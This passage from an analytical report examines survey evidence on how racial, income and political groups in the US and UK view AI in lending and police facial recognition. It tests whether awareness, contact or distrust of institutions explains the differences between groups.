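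Some respondents did think about who would gain or lose. A 32-year-old woman thought a fuller picture could help someone whose credit score had fallen during a difficult period. A 46-year-old man worried that opaque algorithms could lead to redlining, the practice of denying loans and other services to minority neighbourhoods. These are essentially the two sides of the debate about alternative data, which could help people with thin or damaged credit records but could also introduce proxies for race.

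The public was also much more likely to think the finance score would work (54%) than that it would be fair (32%), by far the largest gap among the four uses. So at least 22% of adults must have thought the score would identify good customers but treat consumers unfairly, and a more accurate model would not necessarily change their minds.

### Concern about bias in American finance

The most detailed recent American evidence comes from Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026). The research organisation NORC questioned 4,073 adults in English or Spanish between 12 September and 16 October 2025. It drew them from a panel it recruits by randomly sampling households. The survey's questions about "financial services" covered insurance and investment as well as banking and lending.

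Of the respondents, 75% were at least somewhat concerned that AI in financial services could lead to unfair or biased treatment, and 31% were very concerned. Consumer Reports highlights differences in strong concern by political party and chatbot use. Among Democrats and people who lean Democratic, 39% were very concerned, compared with 23% of Republicans and people who lean Republican. Among people who had not recently used an AI chatbot, 36% were very concerned, compared with 28% of those who had. Its report mentions no difference by race.

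This is weaker evidence of racial agreement than it might seem. Unless otherwise noted, the report includes only differences that remain statistically significant after controlling for characteristics including party, income, age and education. Black Americans are much more likely than White Americans to be Democrats, so controlling for party could shrink or eliminate a gap that appears in a simple comparison. The question also asked about bias based on "race, gender, age, disability, or other personal characteristics". A White respondent who feared age discrimination and a Black respondent who feared racial discrimination could give the same answer.

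It is also hard to tell from the 75% figure whether people expect AI to make discrimination worse. When asked directly, 26% of respondents said that financial companies' use of AI would increase bias and discrimination, 18% said it would reduce them, 16% expected no effect and 39% were unsure. When respondents could pick up to three of the biggest risks of AI in finance, 16% picked increased bias, compared with 45% for errors and 41% for job losses. Slightly more, 23%, picked reduced bias as one of its biggest benefits. Many Americans seem to consider bias a real possibility without expecting it or ranking it among their main worries.

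### Comfort with automated lending

People were much less comfortable with AI making lending decisions than with AI protecting their accounts.

| Use of AI | Very or somewhat comfortable | Very uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging possible fraud and freezing accounts if needed | 62% | 15% |
| Setting a loan's interest rate from credit score, income and shopping patterns | 33% | 32% |
| Targeting loan offers by location or social media activity | 23% | 44% |
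| Approving or denying mortgage applications | 20% | 46% |

Consumer Reports found no notable demographic differences in these answers, and its survey was large enough to make that result informative. If about 480 of the respondents were Black, in line with their share of the population, a gap of more than about five points in comfort with AI mortgage decisions would probably have been statistically significant, even after accounting for weighting. The survey would very likely have detected a gap as large as the one in Pew's 2018 survey.

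The item on targeted loan offers is the closest to Pew's finance score, since both involve companies using non-financial data to decide what to offer people. The lack of a notable difference on that item is some evidence that the reversed gap has faded or was specific to Pew's wording. But judging whether something is fair to consumers differs from judging how comfortable one would be with it. A Black respondent might expect an algorithm to treat people more fairly than the existing system and still not want it to decide their mortgage.

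Respondents trusted financial companies only slightly less with AI that makes credit decisions than with AI that helps make them. When AI would evaluate credit applications to help decide whether to approve them, 39% at least somewhat trusted the companies to use it responsibly, compared with 35% when AI would make the decisions. Respondents also wanted much the same explanation for a refused loan whether AI or people made the decision. If AI made it, 63% wanted a list of all the factors and how much each one mattered, compared with 61% if people did.

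### Different priorities, different safeguards

Race did make a difference to what respondents wanted from financial companies, though not in a consistent direction.

| | Black | Hispanic | Asian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced bias is a top priority for improving financial services | 32% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Lower costs are a top priority for improving financial services | 28% | 46% | 38% | 47% |
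| Companies should monitor their AI continuously | 42% | 49% | 52% | 64% |
| A human should review an AI error that affected the respondent | 43% | 39% | 43% | 51% |

*The Asian figures cover English speakers only.*

Black respondents were the only group more likely to prioritise reducing bias than lowering costs. White respondents were more than twice as likely to prioritise lowering costs as reducing bias. This is the clearest sign in the survey that Black Americans see discrimination in finance as a bigger problem than others do. But the question was about financial services in general and came before the questions on the benefits and risks of AI. Someone who thinks human loan officers are biased might prioritise reducing bias and welcome an algorithm for that reason.

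Black respondents were the group most concerned about bias in finance, but they appeared less interested than White respondents in safeguards against biased AI. They were 22 percentage points less likely to say that companies should continuously check whether their AI is working fairly and correctly, and eight points less likely to want a human to review an error.

The answers on monitoring are less surprising given the other options. Among all respondents, 23% chose regular checks, such as monthly or yearly, and 11% were unsure. Only 8% thought companies should never check, or should check only after complaints, when the law required it or when the system changed. Many of the Black respondents who did not choose continuous monitoring probably still wanted some monitoring, or had no firm view on how often.

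Another possibility is that Black respondents doubted that the safeguards would work. In Pew's 2021 survey on police facial recognition, Black adults were also less likely than others to say that proposed safeguards would make the technology more acceptable. Human review may be especially unattractive to someone who thinks people caused the bias. Consumer Reports did not ask respondents why they chose or rejected a safeguard, so its survey cannot confirm either explanation.

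The pattern by income is similar, with slightly better evidence of distrust. Among people with household incomes below $30,000, 37% wanted companies to let independent organisations test their AI for bias, compared with 64% of those with incomes of $100,000 or more. But 26% of the lower-income group said nothing would make them trust these companies' AI more, compared with 10% of the higher-income group, so low demand for a safeguard is a poor measure of how safe people feel.

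People on low incomes also have more to gain from being approved for credit. Greater access to credit was a top priority for 27% of those with incomes below $30,000, compared with 10% of those with incomes of $100,000 or more. The communities affected by credit scoring include people whom lenders currently turn away, and some of them may see a new scoring method as an opportunity. Police facial recognition has no close equivalent, because almost nobody wants to be scanned more often.

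### The 2024 survey and commercial polls

An earlier NORC survey of 2,022 adults, conducted in May 2024, had broadly similar results. Consumer Reports' *Many Americans concerned about AI, algorithms* reports that 39% would be very uncomfortable with banks using AI or algorithms to determine whether they qualified for a loan. About a third felt the same about video surveillance that used facial recognition to identify them. In this survey, automated lending caused at least as much strong discomfort as facial recognition, although the surveillance question was not specifically about the police.

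Checkbook's *AI and Algorithms Increasingly Control Our Financial Fates* reports that 66% were at least somewhat uncomfortable with AI in lending. In the 2025 survey, about 80% were uncomfortable with AI that approves or denies mortgages. This difference does not show that discomfort has grown, because a mortgage is a much bigger commitment than most loans and the questions described AI's role differently.

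Consumer Reports' *Majority of Americans are Uncomfortable with AI in Employment, Housing, Healthcare Decisions* reports that older people were more uncomfortable than younger people with AI in lending. The demographic difference on the loan question was again not racial.

The 2024 survey did find a large racial difference on personalised pricing, where a company uses customer data to charge people different prices. White Americans were more likely to oppose it strongly (53%) than Black (37%) or Hispanic (36%) Americans. This is the closest later parallel to Pew's reversed gap, though it concerns customer profiling rather than lending. Strong opposition also rose with age, and White Americans are older on average, so age could explain part of the difference.

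Lenders and other financial companies also publish polls, but these are much weaker evidence. For example, Kikoff's *66% of Consumers Don’t Realize AI Could Help Their Finances* reports a survey of 1,500 consumers, mostly people on lower incomes who were trying to build credit, a group that national surveys struggle to reach in large numbers. But Kikoff sells credit-building products, and it presents respondents' unfamiliarity with AI tools as a missed opportunity. Its headline finding is about awareness of these tools, not whether people would trust a lender's algorithm to judge them.

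### Loan decisions in Britain

More people in Britain think AI would reduce discrimination in lending than think it would increase it. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2024 survey, which also asked about police facial recognition, 44% ticked "less likely than banking professionals to discriminate" as a benefit of using AI to assess loan repayment risk, while 16% ticked the opposite as a concern. Respondents could tick both statements or neither.

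Other concerns were far more common, with 59% worried that AI would be less able than bank staff to take account of individual circumstances, 57% that staff would rely on it too heavily and 54% that it would be hard to understand how it reached a decision. The benefit people most often expected was a faster and easier application (58%). Only 30% thought AI would be more accurate than bank staff at predicting who would repay, a smaller share than expected it to be fairer.

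Public views on discrimination were apparently almost the same for police facial recognition. About 46% thought it would be less likely than the police to discriminate, and 15% thought it more likely. The first figure is inferred because the published list of benefits for facial recognition is missing a row, so its percentages don't match their labels. If the figure is right, the British public as a whole does not see AI as a greater discrimination risk in policing than in lending.

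The British answers look more optimistic than the American ones, but the surveys asked different questions. The British survey compared AI with bank staff, while Consumer Reports asked Americans whether AI would increase or reduce bias and let them say they were unsure. Comparing AI with a human prompts respondents to think about the flaws of the person it would replace.

The best evidence on ethnicity comes from further analysis of the British data by Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) in *BSA 42*. They used a statistical model to compare groups' net benefit scores, controlling for political views, digital skills, income, age and education. Scores run from −3, where concern far outweighs benefit, to +3.

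| Difference in net benefit score | Police facial recognition | Loan assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Asian respondents, compared with people neither Black nor Asian | −0.39 (0.09) | +0.05 (0.11) |
| Black respondents, compared with people neither Black nor Asian | −0.36 (0.16) | −0.03 (0.19) |
| Monthly household income above £1,500, compared with lower incomes | +0.24 (0.05) | +0.16 (0.06) |

*Standard errors are in brackets. A difference about twice as large as its standard error is statistically significant.*

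Both minority groups were significantly more negative than other respondents about police facial recognition, but neither differed significantly on AI in loan decisions. This is the most direct British support for the idea that the perception gap exists in policing but not in credit, since the same people rated both uses on the same scale.

The evidence is much firmer for Asian respondents than for Black respondents. The standard error for Black respondents on loans is 0.19, so the true difference could be anywhere from about −0.40 to +0.34, a range that includes the difference the model found for facial recognition. Black respondents might therefore be just as negative about AI in lending as about facial recognition, and the survey could have missed this because it included so few of them. For Asian respondents, the contrast between the two uses is large enough that it is unlikely to be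 due to chance.

The results also depend somewhat on what else the model includes. The Ada Lovelace Institute's own version took account of sex, awareness of each technology and general attitudes to technological change, but not political views. In that model, Asian respondents were more positive than others about most uses of AI, but not facial recognition or cancer detection. Black respondents' lower score for facial recognition was only just significant in Sippy and colleagues' model, and was not significant in the Institute's.

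People in households with incomes above £1,500 a month, adjusted for household size, had a significantly higher net benefit score for loan assessments than people with lower incomes. The difference was small, though, and income mattered more for views on facial recognition, cancer diagnosis and driverless cars. People on low incomes seem to be warier of AI in general, with no sign of extra wariness about lending. Fear of being refused credit may contribute, but if it were the main reason, income should matter more for loans than for cancer scans.

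In the published results, concern about bias in financial AI followed political views more closely than ethnicity, as in the United States. Among the most left-wing third of respondents, 24% worried that AI would discriminate in loan decisions, compared with 13% of the most right-wing third.

The UK government's tracker survey suggests that AI in lending is unpopular when people compare it with other uses. In the third wave of *Public attitudes to data and AI*, respondents chose between pairs of possible applications. They were averse to AI that assessed the risk of someone failing to repay a loan, and to AI that marked homework, but positive about AI that detected cancer or identified people in need of financial support. The application generally influenced their choices more than the risks or benefits attached to it.

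This is consistent with the mildly positive average score for loan assessments in the Ada Lovelace Institute survey, because someone can see more benefit than harm in automated loan decisions and still prefer almost any medical use. The tracker also suggests that people do not object to AI examining someone's finances as such. Identifying people who need support could use much the same data as predicting who will default, but a prediction of default may lead to a refusal rather than help.

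The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, which covers the fourth wave, found that people with very low digital familiarity recognised that AI could be good for society but were less likely than others to expect to benefit personally. This is consistent with the model of loan attitudes, in which people with basic digital skills scored 0.28 points higher than those without, a larger difference than for income.

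There is little newer British evidence on public attitudes to AI in lending decisions. The FCA, which regulates financial firms in the UK, has published consumer research on AI in financial services, but much of it concerns tools that consumers choose to use themselves, such as money-management apps, rather than models that lenders use to decide who can borrow.

### Whether the data changes people's minds

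Most of these surveys contain little detail about what data a lender's algorithm would use. The Behavioural Insights Team, a research organisation that began inside the British government, ran an online experiment to test whether this matters. It did so for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then a government advisory body, which published the findings in its 2020 review of bias in algorithmic decision-making.

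Participants read about a bank that used an algorithm to help decide on loan applications, and could punish the bank by moving money away from it. This is a more demanding test of disapproval than ticking a box. On average, they moved twice as much money when they learned that the algorithm used social media data, or information that could act as a proxy for characteristics such as sex or ethnicity. They objected more to the proxies than to the social media data.

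The American survey found similar attitudes to alternative data. Consumer Reports asked which types of personal data people would be comfortable with AI using for decisions such as loan approvals. Employment history was the most acceptable, at 36%, followed by education history at 25%. Purchase history was acceptable to 22% and social media activity to 10%, while 40% accepted none of the types listed.

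The experiment also provides tentative evidence that affected communities react more strongly when the risk to them is explicit. The people historically most at risk of discrimination felt most strongly that it was unfair for a bank to use proxies. Women, for example, tended to punish a bank more than men did when its data could stand in for sex. But this was only a tendency, and it concerns sex, so it is weak evidence about how ethnic minorities would respond.

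In its 2018 survey, Pew mentioned "personal characteristics" when describing the finance score but did not tell respondents that these could reveal a person's race. Black and Hispanic respondents might have judged the score less favourably if it had. A fair test would describe the same score to two random halves of a large sample, tell only one half that it could reflect race in this way, and compare how much each ethnic group's answers differed between the halves.

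Some participants in the British experiment thought it fair for a bank to use proxies if they made its decisions more accurate. Salary is a difficult case because it helps show whether someone can afford a loan but also differs, on average, between men and women and between ethnic groups.

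## Whether awareness or direct contact raises concern

Black respondents are more worried than others about police facial recognition but apparently not about AI in lending. This may be because the police technology is more visible. Most people in Britain have heard of it, and some have walked past a van fitted with the cameras, whereas a lender's scoring model works out of sight. People who encounter a system, or hear about someone it has harmed, may learn that it makes mistakes and become more worried. Groups that encounter a system more often would then worry about it more.

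If awareness or direct contact explains why some ethnic groups are more concerned than others, concern should rise with exposure within each group, and the gap between groups should be small where almost nobody is aware of a system. Lending fits the second prediction, but AI in welfare benefits does not, and differences in awareness are too small to explain most of the gap in policing. There is much less evidence on the first prediction because surveys reach few people who know they have dealt with these systems.

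### Which systems people have heard of

The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked UK adults in their 2024 survey whether they had heard of each of eight uses of AI. The table shows awareness of four of these uses alongside the difference between Black respondents and the public.

| Use of AI | Public who had heard of it | Black respondents compared with the public |
|---|---|---|
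| Police facial recognition | 90% | 18 points more concerned |
| Large language models | 61% | 17 points more likely to see a benefit |
| Assessing loan repayment risk | 24% | No significant difference in net benefit score |
| Assessing eligibility for welfare benefits | 18% | 12 points more concerned |

*The comparison for loans is with people who are neither Black nor Asian.*

The explanation fits facial recognition and loans well, but it fits welfare decisions less well. Even fewer people had heard of AI in welfare decisions than in lending, yet Black respondents were still clearly more concerned about it. Public concern about AI in welfare also rose from 44% to 59% between the institutes' 2022–23 and 2024 surveys, while awareness of it hardly changed. The earlier survey left out Northern Ireland and recruited a somewhat different mix of people, so the size of the rise is uncertain.

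People can worry about a system they had never heard of because they learn about it from the questionnaire. Everyone in the 2024 survey answered the questions about loans, including the three-quarters who had not heard of AI being used this way before. They had to rely on what they already thought about banks, computers or being assessed. Similarly, someone who has just learned that software may assess benefit claims can suspect that it will treat them badly without having dealt with it.

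### How much of the policing gap awareness could explain

Since 90% of the public had heard of police facial recognition, awareness cannot differ much between groups. Awareness would explain the most if everyone who was concerned about the technology had heard of it. The 39% of the public who were concerned would then make up 43% of those who had heard of it. If every Black respondent had heard of it, and hearing of it affected them as it affected everyone else, 43% of them would be concerned too. The actual figure was 57%, which is 18 points above the figure for the public. Having heard of the technology therefore explains at most about four of those 18 points, and probably fewer.

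How much people have heard might matter more. The Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* found in January 2025 that 25% of people in England and Wales had heard a lot or a fair amount about police use, 63% had heard a little or hardly anything, and 11% had heard nothing. Black respondents were significantly more likely than others to have heard a lot or a fair amount, as they would need to be for this explanation to hold.

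The published findings do not include the size of this difference in awareness, but it would have to be very large to account for the gap in concern. Suppose people who had heard a lot or a fair amount were 30 percentage points more likely to be concerned than people who had heard less, which would be a strong effect. Black respondents would then need to be 60 points more likely to have heard that much to produce an 18-point gap.

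Among other groups in the Home Office survey, hearing more about police use did not always go with opposition. Men, graduates and lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents, like Black respondents, had heard more about police use and were more likely to oppose it. People aged 55 and over had also heard more but were more likely to support it. Asian respondents were more likely than others never to have heard of it, but also more likely to call retrospective searches and live searches for suspects "never acceptable".

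The best-known type of facial recognition is also the most widely accepted. About 26% of respondents had heard at least a fair amount about retrospective searches, which 81% found always or usually acceptable. Only 12% had heard as much about operator-initiated use, which 50% found acceptable. The two uses differ in many ways besides publicity, but publicity has evidently not turned most people against retrospective searches.

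All these figures are limited because the researchers asked how much people had "heard or read", but not what. Someone who had read about a wrongful arrest and someone who had read about the capture of a murderer could both answer "a fair amount". Among the 422 respondents who had heard of police using facial recognition in their own area, 49% had come across it on social media, 36% on television or radio news and 29% in newspapers. If Black and White people see different stories, they could hear the same amount and still draw different conclusions.

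In the Ada Lovelace Institute's statistical model of net benefit scores, six of the eight uses of AI had higher scores among people who had heard of them. Loan assessment was one of the six, which is the opposite of what would be expected if awareness raised concern. These results do not prove that information reassures people, because those who like a technology may be more inclined to read about it.

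Police facial recognition and large language models were the two exceptions, where awareness did not go with a higher score. A shortage of unaware people to compare doesn't fully explain the facial recognition result, because even fewer people had never heard of driverless cars and the association appeared there. News about facial recognition may be mixed enough to leave average opinion unchanged. It could also reassure White people while worrying Black people, but the survey is too small to show this. If the 198 Black respondents were as aware as the public, only about 20 of them had never heard of the technology.

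### What Americans know about AI in lending

In the United States, the groups with the most reason to fear biased lending are less likely to think that lenders use AI. In its 2025 survey, Consumer Reports told respondents that financial companies already use AI and asked what they use it for. Overall, 52% thought companies used it to approve or reject credit applications.

| Believe financial companies use AI for | Black | Hispanic | White | Asian |
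|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit and loan decisions | 46% | 47% | 54% | 59% |
| Fraud detection | 46% | 51% | 62% | 63% |
| Personalised pricing | 35% | 36% | 47% | 49% |

*The Asian figures cover English speakers only.*

White and Asian respondents remained more likely to believe this after the researchers controlled for characteristics including income, education and use of AI chatbots. The largest difference between Black and White respondents was on fraud detection, which most people welcome, so the pattern is not specific to credit. It seems to reflect how familiar people are with financial companies' use of AI in general.

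Lower awareness might explain a small part of why Black Americans are no more uncomfortable than others with automated lending. If learning about AI in credit made someone 30 percentage points more likely to be uncomfortable, raising awareness among Black respondents by eight points, to the level among White respondents, would increase their discomfort by just over two points. An effect of that size could not hide a gap as large as the one in policing.

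Differences in awareness cannot fully explain the racial gap in strong opposition to personalised pricing. White Americans were 12 points more likely than Black Americans to think companies used it and, in the organisation's 2024 survey, 16 points more likely to oppose it strongly. Even if everyone who learned of the practice became strongly opposed to it, the difference in awareness could account for at most 12 of those 16 points.

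People who use AI were more aware of it in lending but no more worried. Among recent chatbot users, 57% thought lenders used AI for credit decisions, compared with 46% of other people, but users were less likely to be very concerned about bias in financial AI. Familiarity did not make people much more comfortable with AI in finance either. Chatbot users were hardly more likely than others to be very comfortable with an algorithm that sets insurance premiums using data from their car (6% against 4%), but far more likely to be very comfortable with AI that gives driving directions (47% against 25%).

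### People who have met an automated lender

Some respondents had dealt with the systems, or thought they had. Consumer Reports asked Americans whether, as far as they knew, they had encountered AI in various dealings with a financial company, and how they felt about the experience.

| Encounter with AI | Had encountered it | Felt positive | Felt negative | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud alert | 22% | 70% | 12% | 18% |
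| Automated credit decision | 16% | 37% | 34% | 29% |
| Personalised loan offer | 15% | 33% | 32% | 35% |
| Customer service chatbot | 46% | 36% | 42% | 22% |

*Feelings are shown as a share of those who had encountered AI in that situation.*

About 650 people reported an automated credit decision, and their feelings were almost evenly divided. The difference between 37% and 34% is well within the margin of error. If contact with automated lending generally worried people, negative feelings should have been more common than positive ones.

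These people were also more favourable than one might expect from the survey's mortgage question, in which only 20% of respondents were comfortable with AI approving or denying applications. Part of the difference is probably that a past decision about a credit card is less daunting than a future one about a house. People who distrust automated lenders may also avoid them.

The larger problem is that the figures do not separate successful applicants from unsuccessful ones. Both someone who got a loan in two minutes and someone who was refused one without a clear reason have had contact with the system, but they learned very different things from it. The warm response to fraud alerts also suggests that people judge an encounter by what the system did for them. Black and Hispanic applicants are refused more often on average, so contact could make these groups more negative even if it has no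 effect on the population as a whole. The published reactions are not broken down by ethnicity, and only about 80 of the 650 people would have been Black.

Many people also don't know whether they have encountered such a system. In the American survey, 16% were unsure whether they had encountered AI in any of the situations. The Ada Lovelace Institute did not ask about personal experience of AI in loan decisions because it expected people to find the question hard to answer. Those who report an encounter may be unusually attentive to technology, or may have used a website that made its decision instantly.

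### Avoiding live cameras

Police cameras are easier to notice, and people can change their route to avoid them. In the Home Office survey reported in *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology*, 67% of respondents said that knowing police were using live facial recognition in a public area would make no difference to whether they entered it. Another 17% would consider avoiding the area or spend less time there, 4% would avoid it completely, and 8% would be more willing to go. People from ethnic minorities were more likely than others to say they would avoid the area or consider doing so.

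The Home Office text does not give percentages by ethnicity. Some appear in Further Reading's *Facial recognition cameras to catch criminals could make town centres 'no-go areas'* (2025), a blog's copy of a press report about the same study. They are second-hand but consistent with the official total of 4%.

| | Would completely avoid the area |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 4% |
| White | 3% |
| Black | 9% |
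| All ethnic minorities | 11% |

If these figures are right, Black respondents were three times as likely as White respondents to say they would stay away, although the gap is only six points. Because only 207 respondents were Black, the true figure for this group could be between about 4% and 14%. A further 21% of ethnic minority respondents would consider minimising their time in the area, so almost a third would change their behaviour, compared with about a fifth of respondents overall.

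The 9% figure for Black respondents is below the average for all ethnic minorities, so the other minority respondents, most of them Asian, must have been slightly more likely to avoid the cameras. Asian respondents were the group most likely never to have heard of police facial recognition. Avoidance, like outright rejection, does not seem to depend on having heard a lot about the technology.

People may not do what they said they would when a van is parked between them and the station. Ipsos asked respondents about a van on their local high street, and 29% said it would make no difference to how safe they felt.

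Avoidance also complicates comparisons between people who have and have not been scanned. If the most worried people stay away from cameras, those who walk past them will be less worried on average, even if being scanned increases concern. A survey taken at a single point in time could then show no effect, or make scanning appear to reduce concern.

### Places where police scan more faces

Comparing places avoids some of this problem, because most people do not choose where to live based on police cameras. In London, police used live facial recognition 180 times in 2024, and over half of the deployments were in areas where the Black share of the population was above the city's average, according to the London Assembly's *Over half of all facial recognition deployments last year* (2025). One of these areas was Thornton Heath in Croydon, where 40% of residents are Black.

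Londoners do not appear to be much more worried than other people. Jaffer reported that in 2026 polling by Opinium, 72% of Londoners wanted the public to have a say in how facial recognition is used, and two-thirds worried that errors could lead to the arrest of innocent people. Nationally, 69% wanted a say and 61% feared being wrongly implicated, according to GB News' *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught by 'Big Brother'*. A company that sells facial verification commissioned both sets of figures, so the levels call for more caution than the comparison does. Differences of three to six points could easily be chance in a sample of a few hundred Londoners. The lack of a clear difference fits the ICO results on comfort, which did not vary significantly by region.

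Living in London is a crude measure of contact, though. Many Londoners have never seen a camera van, and the people scanned in Thornton Heath include shoppers and commuters from elsewhere. Most contact is also uneventful. Jaffer reports that live cameras at railway stations had produced no confirmed matches after six months, so a passenger who passed them every day would have had little direct experience of the system working or making mistakes.

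The Home Office survey comes closest to measuring direct contact. Of the 422 respondents who knew of local police use, 29% had learned of it from police vans, which is about 120 people, or 3% of the sample. If Black respondents were as likely as others to be in this group, it would include six or seven of them, and even at three times that rate it would include only about 20.

None of the surveys discussed here compares people of the same ethnicity who have and have not had contact with a system. The planned national rollout of live facial recognition would make this comparison possible, because police normally have to announce its use, according to POST. Researchers could survey residents before and after the vans arrive, along with residents of similar areas without vans. They would need about 400 Black residents in each type of area to have a good chance of detecting a ten-point difference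 in concern. That is roughly twice the number of Black respondents in either the Home Office or the Ada Lovelace survey.

### Public panels and personal accounts

People who receive detailed information about a system in public panels may learn about its benefits as well as its errors, so they do not necessarily become hostile to it. *AI in Policing Public Dialogue Publication* describes workshops in which 58 members of the public heard from specialists in AI and policing. Participants discussed concerns but also saw the technology as a way to work faster and reduce human error. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *The Citizens' Biometrics Council* describes a similar exercise, in which members of the public considered how biometric technologies should be governed and made recommendations.

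In June 2026, the Police Foundation's *Focus groups on policing and technology* (2026) brought together 36 people from London, where the use of live cameras is most prominent. Many were frustrated with everyday policing, but most supported greater use of technology, with conditions. Panels and focus groups like these show how people reason when they have time to talk. They are too small to show whether Black participants responded differently to the same information, and they do not reproduce the experience of being stopped in the street.

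The people with the most direct experience are those whom the software has wrongly matched. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* mentions a man police arrested for a burglary in a city he had never visited. Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime, took the Metropolitan Police to the High Court after officers held him because of a false match by live facial recognition. Such experiences probably make people more worried.

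But too few cases are known for direct experience to explain attitudes across a whole population. Live cameras in London produced ten recorded false alerts in 2024–25, while the 18-point gap in concern, if it applies to all Black adults in the UK, represents several hundred thousand people. Almost all of them must have formed their views in some other way, perhaps by hearing about cases like Thompson's or from their own experience of the police.

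An interview in South West Londoner illustrates the second possibility. A woman who opposed live facial recognition compared it to stop and search, which police used on Black people 4.5 times as often as on White people in 2022–23. She wanted more evidence that the cameras worked, but she also expected officers to "forge a reason if you fit a particular description", a view someone could form without ever having been scanned.

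## Distrust of institutions as an explanation

Many researchers think people judge a technology largely by whether they trust the institution using it. For example, more accurate software would not reassure a woman who expects officers to invent a reason for stopping her, because her worry is about the police. If these researchers are right, Black people could be more worried about police facial recognition than White people even if both groups thought the software worked equally well.

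Trust in the police strongly predicts support for the technology. But the published figures suggest that it could explain a gap of about five percentage points in support much more easily than the 18-point gap in concern between Black adults and the public in Britain. It also does little to explain why British Asians are more concerned than average.

### Where the idea comes from

Research on policing has long distinguished between the outcome of a decision and procedural justice, which is how fairly an authority reaches it. Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial fairness?*, describe two parts of procedural justice: whether decisions are consistent and accurate, and whether officers treat people with respect and let them have their say. People who think the police acted fairly tend to accept a decision that goes against them, because they believe the officer was at least trying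 to do the right thing.

Most people see little of how the police treat others, so they cannot easily tell whether stops and arrests are distributed fairly across a city. They may judge this by whether officers seem to follow a fair process. Hobson and colleagues suggest that people use trust as a similar shortcut when they know little about a technology. Few people can assess a face-matching algorithm, but most have an opinion of the police and can use that opinion to guess where officers would point the cameras and whether they would admit a mistake.

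Trust also depends on what the police do. Yesberg, Jackson and Bradford (2020) note that bad encounters with officers seem to damage trust far more than good ones build it. A group that officers stop more often could therefore lose trust overall even if most of the stops were polite.

The ICO survey partly tests this. People who had been arrested or convicted were about as comfortable with police facial recognition as people who had reported a crime or had no contact with the justice system, so contact alone does not seem to matter much. But the smallest of these groups had only 86 people, and the comparison does not separate people officers treated well from people they treated badly, which is the difference that should matter under the theory.

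### Trust and support for facial recognition

Bradford, Yesberg and colleagues (2020), in *Live facial recognition*, tested the idea using a survey of 1,092 Londoners. Just under 60% found police use of live facial recognition acceptable, according to LSE's *Support for increased police powers depends on public trust* (2020). Concern about privacy was the main reason people rejected it, but this seemed to matter less to people who trusted the police and thought their powers were legitimate. Views of the police predicted acceptance much better than worry about crime did.

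Evidence from the United States is similar. *Facial Recognition Technology in Policing* (Miethe, Dudinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports a national survey in which the effect of privacy concerns on support varied with trust in the police.

The clearest figures come from the Home Office survey of England and Wales, *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology*.

| Trust in the police | Respondents | Support police facial recognition |
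|---|---|---|
| Completely | 298 | 81% |
| Somewhat | 2,386 | 72% |
| Not very much | 900 | 46% |
| Not at all | 306 | 30% |

The 51-point difference between the top and bottom rows is far too large to be due to chance. But only 39% of people who did not trust the police at all opposed the technology, while 30% supported it and the rest were neutral or undecided. This group made up only about a quarter of the technology's opponents in the survey, so most opponents had at least a little trust in the police.

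The ICO found a similar pattern, with 81% of people who had a positive view of the police comfortable with their use of facial recognition, compared with 34% of those who had a negative view. However, views of the technology mattered at least as much. Among people who thought facial recognition was accurate, 83% were comfortable with police use, compared with 30% of those who thought it was not. These figures therefore don't show that people judge the institution more than the tool. The two judgements are also hard to separate, because someone who trusts the police may assume that they would only buy software that works.

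Trust in the police also cannot explain why people accept some police uses of AI much more readily than others. In the Home Office survey, far more people accepted retrospective searches than accepted officers using a phone app, although the police would be using both. *Public attitudes towards the use of automatic facial recognition technology* (2021), a study covering several countries, found high agreement with police using the technology to search for missing people and people who had committed crimes, but not to track citizens or in day-to-day policing.

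Trust might still affect how people react to each use. Some of the ICO's focus group participants worried about "bad apples" misusing the phone app, which leaves more to the individual officer's discretion than a retrospective search of CCTV footage does. If that worry is common, the gap in acceptance between people who trust the police and people who do not should be larger for the app than for retrospective searches. The Home Office asked the same respondents about trust and about each use, so its data could be used to check this.

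### How much of the gap trust could explain

If one ethnic group trusts the police less than another, and people with less trust support facial recognition less, the first group will support it less than the second. An example with invented levels of trust shows how large the gap might be.

| Trust in the police | Group A (invented) | Group B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Completely | 10% | 5% |
| Somewhat | 62% | 45% |
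| Not very much | 21% | 35% |
| Not at all | 7% | 15% |

Group A is similar to the Home Office sample as a whole, while group B is less trusting. Suppose that support at each level of trust is the same in both groups and matches the Home Office figures. Overall support is then the average of those figures, weighted by the share of the group at each level:

- Group A: (0.10 × 81) + (0.62 × 72) + (0.21 × 46) + (0.07 × 30) = 64.5%
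- Group B: (0.05 × 81) + (0.45 × 72) + (0.35 × 46) + (0.15 × 30) = 57.1%

In group A, 72% trust the police at least somewhat, compared with 50% in group B. This 22-point difference in trust produces a gap in support of about 7.5 points.

Trust is a mediator in this example, meaning that group membership affects support by affecting trust. Group membership may also affect support in other ways. If actual support in group B were 52%, the total gap would be 12.5 points, of which trust would account for 7.5 and something else for the other five.

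The ICO found a difference of about five points in comfort, and the London survey found a difference of about the same size in support for using live cameras to identify serious criminals. Both are smaller than a gap of 7.5 points, so a moderate difference in trust could fully explain either one.

The 18-point gap in concern is much harder to explain this way. In the Home Office survey, about 73% of people who trusted the police completely or somewhat supported the technology, compared with about 42% of everyone else, a difference of 31 points. If concern varied as much with trust, an 18-point gap would require the share of people who trust the police to be almost 60 points lower among Black adults. Concern might depend on trust more strongly than support does, but even if it varied by 47 points, as comfort did in the ICO survey, that share would still have to be nearly 40 points lower.

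Actual differences in trust seem to be smaller. The Crime Survey for England and Wales, a large official survey, has generally found that Black people have less confidence in their local police than White people do, but the gap is far less than 40 points. In the United States, Mahoning Matters' *How do Black Americans feel about police?* (2025) reports Gallup polling in which Black Americans were less positive about the police than White Americans, and younger Black adults were less positive than those aged 65 and over.

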